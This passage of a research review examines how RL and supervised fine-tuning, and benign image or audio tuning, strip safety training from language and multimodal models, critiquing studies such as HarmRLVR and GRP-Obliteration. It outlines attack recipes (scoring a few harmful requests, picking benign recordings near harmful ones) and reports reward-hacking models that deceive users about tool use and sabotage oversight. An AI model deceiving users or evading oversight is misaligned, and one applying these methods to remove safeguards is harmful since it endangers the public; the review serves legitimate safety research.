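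Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *TokenBuncher*: the size of the training signal is at most a constant times the square root of the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. A model that always gave the same refusal would leave RL nothing to strengthen, and some proposed defenses build on this.

RL also changes what a company that sells fine-tuning can check. In SFT the customer uploads example answers, which a filter can inspect, whereas in RL the customer supplies requests and a scorer. The harmful answers appear only during training, when the company's own copy of the model writes them. OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines all sell RL fine-tuning. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b through Tinker, the Thinking Machines service, and put the cost of such an attack at as little as $20.

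### From 64 requests to one

In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 64 harmful requests from 16 categories, without answers, and used Qwen3-8B to score the responses. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models' answers to 820 other harmful requests from 1 to 5. The ASR, which here counts only answers with the top grade, averaged 96.0% after the attack. With only ten training requests, it reached 89.1% on Llama-3-8B.

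The damage was hard to undo with the same method. When the team reversed the scores to reward refusals, the ASR of the attacked Llama model only fell from 96.9% to 96.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81% to 53%. The same reversed scoring cut the ASR of DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, which had not been attacked, from 29% to 0.4%. The likely reason, as in the toy case, is that a model that complies every time produces no refusals to reward.

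Microsoft researchers needed even less data. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on one fairly mild request for a fake news article that could cause panic. GPT-4.1 scored the answers during training, and separate evaluators graded the tests. The table shows five of the models before and after training. Sorry-Bench is a set of harmful requests in many narrow categories, and StrongREJECT uses a stricter evaluator. The last two columns show ability scores.

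| Model | Sorry-Bench ASR | StrongREJECT score | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2% → 93.0% | 0.2% → 45.7% | 68.8% → 56.2% | 79.1% → 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% → 97.5% | 2.2% → 72.4% | 74.9% → 73.8% | 84.4% → 81.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.3% → 76.4% | 17.5% → 63.7% | 78.6% → 75.0% | 87.4% → 87.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.0% → 96.8% | 11.6% → 63.7% | 81.0% → 71.0% | 92.1% → 70.6% |
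| DeepSeek distilled Llama-8B | 69.8% → 96.8% | 34.3% → 65.2% | 58.6% → 25.0% | 78.6% → 73.7% |

The effect spread far beyond fake news. Before training, gpt-oss-20b refused every Sorry-Bench request in 25 of the 44 categories. Afterwards it complied with at least 60% of the requests in every category. Before the attack, the model complied with two of the benchmark's ten fake news requests, so it probably complied with the training request some of the time too. The attack might not have worked with a request that the model always refused.

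The spread suggests that training on one request weakened something that all refusals share. Gemma-3-12B rated the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9 before and after the attack. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. This differs from self-jailbreaking, in which reasoning models still classify a request as harmful but help anyway. The attacked model still rated most of the requests as fairly harmful, though, so a change in judgment can't be the whole explanation.

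The team ran a similar attack on a safety-trained image generator, using sexual prompts. The share of harmful images for these prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent or disturbing prompts was smaller and less consistent. The team explains that a language model already has the knowledge it refuses to share, so removing the refusals makes all of it available, whereas an image generator may never have learned some of the harmful material well.

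GRP-Obliteration kept most of the models' ability on average, but the last two columns of the table show some large losses. Russinovich and colleagues compared it only with two methods that remove refusals by editing the weights directly, not with SFT. Some of its lead came from comparison models that had been edited badly. One Ministral model, edited by someone else and downloaded for the comparison, scored 1.7% on school mathematics, against 84.8% for the original. The paper is strong evidence that one request can be enough to undo safety training, but little evidence on whether RL beats SFT. Microsoft (2026) said in its announcement that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

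### Scoring the answer, or the reasoning as well

With a reasoning model, the attacker can score either the final answer alone or the chain of thought as well. Liu and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-8B.

| What the attacker scored | Thinking | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | On | 69.7% |
| Answer and chain of thought | On | 84.0% |
| Answer only | Off | 91.5% |

The chain of thought gave Qwen3 some protection, because its reasoning often still led to a refusal when the reward scored only the answer. Scoring the reasoning removed much of this protection, but the attack still worked best with the chain of thought switched off. Sampling more answers per request raised the attack success rate on Qwen3 from 84.0% to 94.1% but made almost no difference for Llama-3. This fits the toy case, because a model that refuses more reliably needs more tries before one of its answers complies.

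Scoring only the answer was enough to reach 96.5% on DeepSeek's distilled model, which had no dedicated safety training. It also changed how gpt-oss-20b reasoned. After the attack through Tinker, the model used its chain of thought to plan how to comply, where it had previously planned a refusal, although the scorer was never given the chain. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so if a chain of thought leads to a high-scoring answer, training strengthens the chain along with the answer. Huang and Balashankar's team nevertheless call the change in reasoning surprising.

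The harm score for gpt-oss-20b, judged by Qwen3-8B, rose from 5.3% to 53.0% on one benchmark, from 0.2% to 67.7% on another and from 0.25% to 79.2% on a third. The safety reasoning that OpenAI had trained into the model did not prevent this.

Liu and colleagues report that SFT on bare answers left the reasoning chains empty. After RL, the models still reasoned about how to carry out the request, but not about whether they should. An attacker would normally prefer RL, because the model can still use its reasoning on hard tasks.

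### Does RL do more damage than supervised training?

Liu et al. and Feng et al. both conclude that it does. Liu et al. ran SFT on the same 64 requests, with harmful answers from a Gemma model whose safety training had already been removed. In the table, ASR is averaged over two benchmarks, and accuracy over two text classification tasks and school mathematics. Both are percentages.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
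|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8 | 84.3 | 96.9 | 78.3 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 87.2 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama-8B | 29.0 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 89.7 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |

RL has the higher ASR on all five models, but the grading favors it. Qwen3-8B scored the training and GPT-4o-mini graded the tests, but both followed the same usage policy and five-step scale, so RL trained the models toward the definition of harm that the test used. The SFT models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, which kept them from getting the top grade, the only one that counts toward the ASR. On Llama-3, the average grades were much closer than the success rates, at 4.81 out of 5 for SFT and 4.96 for RL.

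The team checked GPT-4o-mini against human graders on 50 answers, and 96% of its grades were within one point of the human grades. But one point can separate a success from a failure here, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini reliably tells the two apart.

RL also took more training. The best RL checkpoints came after three to five times as many passes through the requests as the best SFT checkpoints, and each RL pass required generating and scoring several answers to every request. The team chose both sets of checkpoints by their harmfulness on the tests, so the success rates for both are probably a little high.

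SFT reduced accuracy in only two of the five models, the Llama chat models, even though accuracy is supposed to be RL's clearest advantage. RL also reduced Llama-3.1's accuracy by almost 6 points. Most of Llama-3's loss after SFT was in school mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 51.6%. On a harder mathematics test, neither attack changed accuracy by more than a point.

Feng and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They fine-tuned three models on about 4,000 harmful requests, and SFT also used the answers that came with them. Training took 40 to 55 minutes for RL and 30 to 55 minutes for SFT on the same two GPUs. They ran SFT at three strengths, which set how far each update moved the weights. The test requests came from different benchmarks than the training requests, and two judges graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that a classifier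 judged harmful.

| Attack | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, StrongREJECT | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 15.0 |
| SFT, gentle | 22.8 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 30.4 |
| SFT, medium | 38.3 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| SFT, strong | 44.0 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 11.8 |
| RL | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 |

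For this model, SFT either left most refusals in place or badly damaged the model's mathematics, while RL did neither. The last column shows accuracy on questions about dangerous expert knowledge. The team had reworded these questions to make the malicious purpose explicit, and the original model would have refused many of them. Most of the rise from 15.0% to 65.3% therefore probably comes from a greater willingness to answer. It is not good evidence that RL taught the model anything dangerous.

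The gap in willingness is smaller and less stable. On HarmBench, RL led the best SFT run by only 1 point for this model, and by 6 and 13 points for the other two. On StrongREJECT, the lead was 7 to 13 points. The second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, rated the RL model as the most harmful in all six comparisons. The trade-off between harm and ability was also milder for Ministral-8B. Gentle SFT got harmful answers to 69.0% of the StrongREJECT requests, against 83.7% for RL, and left the model's school mathematics score intact.

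Both studies share a weakness in their comparison of SFT with RL, which is that the model being attacked did not write the SFT answers. Training on text unlike a model's own output does extra damage, as the work on the safety tax and on benign fine-tuning has found. In RL, the model trains on its own output. Liu and colleagues measured how far each attack had moved Llama-3's behavior on ordinary tasks, and found a KL divergence of 0.13 for SFT and 0.02 for RL. RL's advantage could therefore come mostly from the text rather than the rewards. Testing this would require having the model write many answers and running SFT on the harmful ones, which neither study did.

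Not needing harmful answers is also less of a practical advantage than it may seem, because an attacker can get them from a model without safety training, as Liu's team did, about as easily as they can get a scorer. The advantage would be greatest for expert tasks where nobody has good answers to copy, but the attacker would then need a scorer that can recognize a correct answer.

All of these models are small, and larger ones may resist better. Huang and Balashankar's team also trained three Qwen3 vision-language models on an ordinary agent task, mixing in harmful text requests about one time in five. After training, the harm score was 37.1% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 13.9% for 4 billion and 11.2% for 8 billion. The team did not report the scores before training, so the trend is suggestive at best. Qwen3-8B, a text model of the same size as the largest of these, lost almost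 all its resistance when all the requests were harmful.

### Rewarding wrong answers

The requests in these attacks were harmful, so a filter could detect them. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an RL experiment that trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on ordinary requests for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance. Only the scoring could make the training harmful. One scorer rewarded accurate answers, and the other rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code.

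Training with the bad scorer caused emergent misalignment. On 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the models gave malicious or unethical answers more often as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the reported results come from the latest checkpoint at which few answers were incoherent. This makes it less likely that these answers are just noise from a broken model.

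SFT had already produced this effect, but it gives the model thousands of complete bad answers to copy, while RL gives it only a number for each answer. The team infers that general misalignment is easy to specify, probably because the model already has some representation of it from pretraining. Some chains of thought fit this idea. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the models trained on bad rewards sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

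The team repeated the experiment on a version of o3-mini trained without safety data, and it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. In the matching SFT experiments on GPT-4o, safety training had made little difference. The team suggests that a model's starting behavior matters more in RL than in SFT. This fits the toy case, since RL can only strengthen what the model sometimes does already. Good safety training may therefore slow this kind of damage, though it did not prevent it in the ordinary o3-mini.

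A scorer can also reward bad behavior by accident. Models often learn to cheat on imperfect rewards, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The same paper studied GPT-4o and o3-mini models trained to cheat on real programming tasks. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive users about using tools and to sabotage oversight, which a developer who ran only that test would have missed.

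Harmful training data can also corrupt the scorer. Many developers use a reward model as the scorer, which is a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that fine-tuning reward models on narrow harmful data reversed their preferences in unrelated areas, while benign data did not. Their general ability barely changed, so ordinary tests might not catch the problem. Teams often reuse reward models across projects, so a damaged one could affect the preferences of every model it helps train.

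## Can harmless images or recordings weaken a model's safety training?

A model that learns to handle images or sound usually refuses less often, even when its training data contain nothing harmful. Part of this drop in refusals appears as soon as a prompt includes an image, whatever the image shows. The rest comes from changes to the language model's weights during training. The worst figure for audio models is harmful answers to 87% of requests, after training on data that researchers selected for closeness to harmful content. Ordinary data weakened safety much less.

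### Building a vision-language model

Most VLMs start from a finished chat model, which developers usually adapt to images in two phases (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025, *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*). First, they train the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, using image captions. Then, in visual instruction tuning, they train this layer and the language model together on many questions and answers about images. The encoder often stays frozen, as in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026). Open developers rarely include safety data in either phase, so the VLM relies on refusals that the chat model learned from text.

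The refusals a model learns in safety training can weaken in two ways. An image produces activations in the language model unlike any that its safety training covered, so a harmful request may no longer trigger a refusal. Visual instruction tuning also changes the model's weights, which can weaken refusals of typed requests.

### What an image does to the activations

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, isolated the effect of the image by giving the same VLMs 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with and without a harmless picture. The requests make sense without the picture. The table shows the percentage of answers that a Llama model judged unsafe.

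| Model | Original picture | Blank picture | Caption instead | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Every column uses the same weights, so tuning alone can't explain the increase. The picture's content can't explain it either, because a blank picture had about the same effect. The gap was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% with a picture and 12.7% without one.

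Inside the models, prompts with any image formed a separate cluster from prompts with text only. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift:

h(x, image) = h*(x, image) + α[h(x, blank) − h(x)]

h(x) is the activation for the request x alone, and h(x, blank) is the activation when a meaningless image is added. h* is what the activation would be if the image added only its information, and α sets the size of the shift. The correction comes from rearranging the formula. It adds α[h(x) − h(x, blank)] to the activations while the model answers and requires no training.

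With a separate correction for each request at strength α = 1, LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Using a single correction for all requests takes less computation and lowered the rate to 5.4%. Both methods reduced accuracy on science questions by about 2 points. At α = 2, the correction pushed the activations too far and the model malfunctioned.

This is weaker evidence for the shift account than it looks. The team computed the correction largely from harmful requests, which the model refuses without an image and often answers with one. The difference between its activations with and without an image therefore probably includes whatever makes it refuse, and adding that back would restore refusals regardless of what had suppressed them. The team also didn't measure over-refusal.

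Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. The example answers in visual instruction tuning almost always comply with the request, so the model learns to answer prompts with images. To test this, they trained LLaVA models on ordinary image questions mixed with harmless medical ones whose answers they had replaced with refusals. The models then refused harmful requests hidden in images much more often, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Under both explanations, the model keeps its ability to refuse, but images fail to trigger it.

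### What tuning does to the weights

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned Llama-2-7B-Chat into a vision-language model (VLM) after filtering unsafe text and images out of the training data. The average attack success rate on harmful text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the VLM's rate on harmful requests with images was 96.2%. Its general ability with text barely changed. Some of the lost refusals were excess caution, since the original model refused 68.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the VLM refused 19.6%.

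The tuning considerably changed the activations in layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusals. Freezing those layers during tuning reduced the loss of safety. Freezing the upper layers helped less, even though they changed the most. The benefit was mostly on typed requests and was only modest on images. This fits the idea that images cause a separate problem that protecting the weights does not fix.

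The two studies' results on typed requests seem to conflict. LLaVA-7B still handled 98% of them safely after tuning, while Lee's VLM carried out more than half. The type of request probably explains part of the gap. In Lee's tests, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on plain harmful requests, but from 10.9% to 58.1% on a benchmark built around jailbreaks. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) also found that visual instruction tuning weakens refusals.

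All of this concerns building a VLM, whereas a typical customer starts from a finished one and trains it on, say, receipts or medical scans. The evidence on that case is thinner. Lee and colleagues trained their VLM further on ordinary conversations about images, and its activations on harmful requests stayed similar. But that VLM already answered nearly every harmful request with an image, so it had little safety left to lose. A better test would start from a VLM with safety training on images. Image generators are a warning that such training may not last, because *SPQR* (2025) found that many of their safety methods degrade substantially after benign fine-tuning. (Narrow harmful data also damages VLMs, as *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* reports.)

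### Training a VLM to reason

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning vision-language models with the models they came from. Across all tests, the attack success rate rose from 28.2% to 59.5%, an increase of 31.3 percentage points, though the abstract gives 37.4. The increase was 25.9 points when counting only final answers.

GPT-4o-mini also rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average rating across the ten topics of one benchmark, before and after reasoning training. The image attack uses a picture with key words from the harmful request written on it.

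| Reasoning model | Typed requests | Image attack |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

In the first four models, reasoning training mostly weakened safety on typed requests. Their base models already failed the image attack, so it could do little further harm there. Fang and colleagues present Mulberry-Llama as an exception that became safer and a possible blueprint for safe reasoning models, but it became safer only on typed requests. Its base model was the only one with much resistance to the image attack, and reasoning training removed a good part of that resistance.

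The averages include topics such as financial advice, where every base model already scored about 4 on typed questions and answers probably do little harm. Illegal activity is a clearer case, with an ASR below 3% for Qwen2.5-VL and above 50% for R1-Onevision, which is built on it.

*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found smaller safety losses. It compared seven reasoning VLMs with their base models on three jailbreak benchmarks, and the reasoning models' ASR was 11.5 points higher on average. The increase was about 30 points for LLaVA-CoT but almost zero for a version of MM-Eureka built on a different base model from Fang's, so the training method alone doesn't determine the damage.

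Reasoning training sometimes made models safer on requests that are dangerous only when the image and text are taken together. On one benchmark of such requests, it raised Kimi-VL's safety score from 25.0 to 35.9. Most of the other models scored the same or worse, and R1-Onevision's score fell from 29.9 to 17.3.

Lou's team also tested the shift account on newer models by replacing each image with a written caption. Most models became safer, as the account predicts. But the attack success rate on Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 38.5% to 58.5% on one benchmark and from 5.7% to 44.3% on another. Images do not always weaken refusals, perhaps because some developers now include them in safety training.

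The two studies got different results on whether the chain of thought gives warning of a harmful answer. In Fang and colleagues' tests, 93.7% of harmful answers followed an unsafe chain. Lou and colleagues used a different benchmark and found that about 40% of R1-Onevision's unsafe answers followed a safe chain.

### Harmless recordings

Audio models have a similar structure, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless recordings. They froze the encoders and used LoRA to train only the language models, so any loss of safety must come from changes to the language models' weights.

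The four datasets were spoken factual questions in 11 English accents, a similar synthetic set, multiple-choice questions about speech, and a set with written-out reasoning, used on two of the models. The tests used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, all converted to speech, and a classifier judged the answers.

The team suspected that recordings close to harmful content would do the most damage. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the distance from a harmless recording b to the harmful set is

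d(b) = min over harmful recordings h of [1 − cos(b, h)]

They trained on the recordings with the smallest distances. They measured distance with the model's own encoder and with three outside encoders, which captured the meaning of the words, the sound of the voice, or both. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, in percent, after training on a quarter of the accented questions.

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
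|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Random quarter | 5.4 | 13.9 | 5.2 |
| Closest, model's own encoder | 58.1 | 14.8 | 30.1 |
| Closest in meaning | 87.1 | 20.2 | 9.4 |
| Closest in sound | 34.6 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Closest in the mixture | 33.1 | 21.4 | about 30 |

How close an encoder places a harmless recording to a harmful request has little to do with their topics. For example, one encoder placed a question about when the polio vaccine was developed close to a request for hacking instructions. A person therefore couldn't identify the risky recordings by listening to them.

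Roh and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one processes sound. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output before the language model receives it, which probably discards most of the detail about the voice, so selecting recordings by sound did no harm. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output straight to the language model, and sound mattered more than meaning. This explanation is plausible, but they also trained Kimi-Audio with larger updates and more passes over the data than the other two, which could explain part of its much larger loss of safety.

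A control experiment supports the idea that model design plays some role. Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate was 20.2% after training on the audio of the selected questions, but only 2.1% after training on transcripts of the same questions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on the transcripts (16.4%) than on the audio (9.4%).

Safety losses on the other datasets were uneven. On the synthetic questions and the multiple-choice set, again with selected data, the attack success rate reached 33–71% for Kimi-Audio and 7–25% for Audio Flamingo 3, but stayed below 2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The reasoning set barely changed the rate for either model trained on it. The team attributes this to models catching themselves while they reason, but Qwen2.5-Omni also hardly changed on two datasets without reasoning.

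The team also measured a refusal signal in the late layers. In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the quarter of the audio closest in meaning, but largely survived training on the transcripts. They conclude that the model still recognizes harm but no longer refuses, whereas text models lose both abilities. That contrast is doubtful, because Guo and colleagues found that text models also keep much of what they need to recognize harm. The measurement is weak for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the team defined the refusal direction using the only harmful request that the original model had answered.

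Placing an instruction to refuse harmful requests before each prompt brought the AdvBench ASR below 1% in one badly damaged version of each model, though the team didn't report its effect on harmless requests. Training on the recordings farthest from harmful content made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before, but Qwen2.5-Omni still lost some safety.

### From selected data to ordinary data

The 87.1% figure on AdvBench is a worst case. The same Kimi-Audio model gave harmful answers to only 26.3% of the SafetyBench requests, up from 14.2% before training. Using the closest half of the recordings instead of the closest quarter lowered the AdvBench figure to 27.5%. Adding café noise to the training recordings lowered it to 1.0%, and adding traffic noise lowered it to 18.5%.

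Nobody could make such a selection by accident, because it requires comparing the data with a set of harmful requests. With a random quarter of the data, Kimi-Audio's ASR was 5.4%, about a sixteenth of the worst case and barely above its starting point. But a customer would normally use all the data, and the closest test to that used a random three quarters. After that training, the ASR was 32.7% for Kimi-Audio, 24.6% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 11.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni. All three are well above the starting points, although Kimi-Audio's 2.9% with a random half suggests that chance plays a large part.

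Even the random runs may not match what a careful developer would do. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety tests should use training settings that serve a real capability goal. In the audio study, two of the three damaged models that the team checked had also lost 4 to 5 points on a general reasoning test, so a developer who tracked ability might have trained more gently. Still, a customer's narrow dataset could happen to be similar to harmful content, and an attacker could deliberately choose such recordings, which would pass any filter looking for harmful content.

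## Does harmful training in text carry over to images, and the reverse?

Harmful behavior that a vision-language model learns from image examples partly carries over to typed prompts. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether training on harmful text alone makes a model respond harmfully to images, but indirect evidence suggests it would. Safety training on text also protects against many image attacks, though much less when only the image shows the danger.

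The table sets out the four cases. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse.

| Harmful training data | Tested on typed prompts | Tested on prompts with images |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Broad misalignment in all nine models tested | Empty: no direct test |
| Images with text | Score of 1.2 after a small update, 41.2 after a much larger one | Score of 39.1 after the small update, 70.7 after the larger one |

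By far the most evidence is for models trained and tested on text. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all became broadly misaligned after training on each of several narrow harmful datasets, though the Gemma models were clearly less affected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests this happens because misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the narrow task, although a model can learn to do the latter.

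### Training on prejudiced answers about faces

The bottom row comes from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, a February 2026 study of Google's Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images. The team trained it on photographs of faces, each with a question that invited a racial stereotype and an answer that supplied one. They then tested it on 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 ordinary typed prompts, so the tests measure bad behavior that the user did not ask for rather than compliance with harmful requests.

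The model answered each prompt three times, and another model graded every answer from 0 to 100. The misalignment score is the average, over all prompts, of the worst of the three grades. A score of 70 means that the average worst grade falls in the band labelled "severe" in the grading guide, not that 70% of answers were harmful. The judge also had instructions to choose the higher band when in doubt. Averaging the three grades instead lowers the main result from 70.7 to 55.2.

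The model scored 1.4 on the image questions before training. Afterwards, its score rose with the LoRA rank, the dimension that limits how complex a change the training can make. It scored 39.1 at rank 8, 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256, so the damage leveled off between the two highest ranks. On typed prompts, it scored 1.2 at rank 8 and 41.2 at rank 128. Typed prompts never pass through the image encoder, so the damage on them must come from changes to the language model.

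The team concludes that text-only tests can seriously underestimate misalignment in these models. This holds for the model tested, but the gap between 70.7 and 41.2 does not show that models are generally less safe with images than with text. All the training examples contained images, so the image test was closer to the training data, and earlier work on emergent misalignment found that models behave worse on prompts that resemble their training data. The two tests also asked different questions.

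The image scores are also harder to interpret because the judge's instructions list misdescribing the picture as a sign of misalignment. One answer scored 95 after describing a skydiving scene that was not in the photograph. Training that only damaged the model's ability to describe pictures would therefore raise the image score but not the text score. Even so, a developer who tested the rank 8 model only with typed prompts would have seen a score of 1.2 and passed it.

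When the training data was 10% harmful and 90% benign, the score on image questions still reached 39.12 ± 1.51. But the paper reports exactly the same score and margin of error for the rank 8 model, which was trained entirely on harmful data, so one of the two is probably a copying error. A large effect from 10% harmful data is plausible, because small amounts of harmful text can damage chat models, but this result is weak evidence for it.

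The team also asked how much of the model's internal activity the misbehavior takes up. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most and gives each a size σ_i. The share of the variation in the first k directions is

ρ(k) = (σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ_i²)

Ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in activations from misaligned answers. In the image encoder, fewer than five accounted for most of it. The team infers that the harm lies in a small subspace, which a developer could monitor or remove. However, they analyzed the fine-tuned model's activations and not how those differed from the original model's. Activations in language models tend to concentrate in a few directions, so a model without the harmful training might give a similar result.

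Two remedies worked only partly. Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered the image score from 70.7 to 40.8. The other remedy, steering, changes the model's activations as it answers but not its weights. The team computed the mean difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, c = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original), and subtracted αc at one layer, where α sets the strength. The best setting lowered the score to 50.4. The same strength five layers later gave 69.1, hardly better than no steering, probably because it made the answers less coherent.

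### A reasoning model trained on its own outputs

In *Stealth Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a reasoning VLM, on 499 harmful examples derived from its own outputs. The attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0% to 65.2%, and the model's general ability hardly changed.

The attack was only slightly more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples with written-out reasoning, which reached 61.0%, but it reduced the model's ability much less. On a test of mathematics with images, the original model scored 61.1%, the model trained on its own outputs 60.5%, and the model trained on outside examples with reasoning 54.0%. Training on outside examples without reasoning lowered the score to 45.0%.

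The studies of reinforcement learning attacks never ran supervised training on harmful text in the model's own style, and this experiment comes close to doing so. It supports the suspicion that such text damages the model's general abilities less, at least in one small model. A safety check based on a drop in general test scores would therefore miss this attack.

The result is also weak evidence about the bottom left cell of the table. The training examples combined a question, an image and a chain of thought, while AdvBench consists of written requests. But a chain of thought is text, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the harm came through the images.

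### Does text-only safety training protect against images?

There is much more evidence on safety than on harm. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, started from the design of these models: whatever the input, everything ends up in the language model. Safety training on text should then cover images too. They used unlearning, a form of fine-tuning that makes harmful answers less likely. Its objective has three parts:

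L = −η_1 × ℓ(harmful answer) + η_2 × ℓ(refusal) + η_3 × KL(original model ‖ current model)

ℓ is the ordinary training loss, so the minus sign pushes the model away from the harmful answer. The last term, which applies to harmless prompts, keeps the model close to its original behavior, and the η values set the balance.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only unlearning cut the success rate of one attack that combines images and text from 75.7% to 7.5%, and that of another set of attacks from 37.5% to 1.8%. Unlearning on a narrow set of harmful images reduced these rates less, to 28.5% and 21.0%. The team concluded that using image data brought no benefit and could take six times as much computation.

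Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *VLSBench* that the benchmarks were too easy. In many of them, the typed question reveals what is harmful in the picture, for example by naming the crime shown, so a model can refuse without looking at the image. They call this visual leakage. To measure it, they had a safety classifier judge image–text pairs from four benchmarks, and then the text alone. In one benchmark, it judged 54.8% of the pairs harmful, and 54.4% harmful from the text alone. The gap was below one percentage point in all four.

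This probably overstates the leakage a little. The classifier was a version of Llama Guard, and the team later switched to GPT-4o because it was better at judging cases without leakage. A classifier that relies mostly on the text would show little difference between the two conditions. But the paper's examples make the problem clear enough.

The paper's own benchmark, VLSBench, has about 2,200 image–question pairs in which the question looks harmless and the danger is visible only in the picture. In one pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes and the question asks about getting fast results from "this equipment". The table compares SFT on text-only safety data with SFT on image–text safety data. It shows the percentage of safe answers, which on VLSBench are refusals and answers with an adequate warning.

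| Model | SafeBench (leaky): before | Text only | Images with text | VLSBench: before | Text only | Images with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64.6 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.2 | 98.8 | 100 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

On the leaky benchmark, the two kinds of training performed nearly equally well. On VLSBench, text-only training did worse than image training for every model, which supports the objection. Text-only training still produced more than four fifths of the improvement that image training did in Qwen2-VL, and about half in the smaller LLaVA model. Neither kind of training made the LLaVA models safe.

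Some of the gain in Qwen2-VL may come from general caution, which raises scores on VLSBench because every pair in it is unsafe. On one test of general ability with images, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after the text-only training and to 30.3 after the image training. The model could have lost some of those points by refusing harmless questions.

### Safety training in both directions

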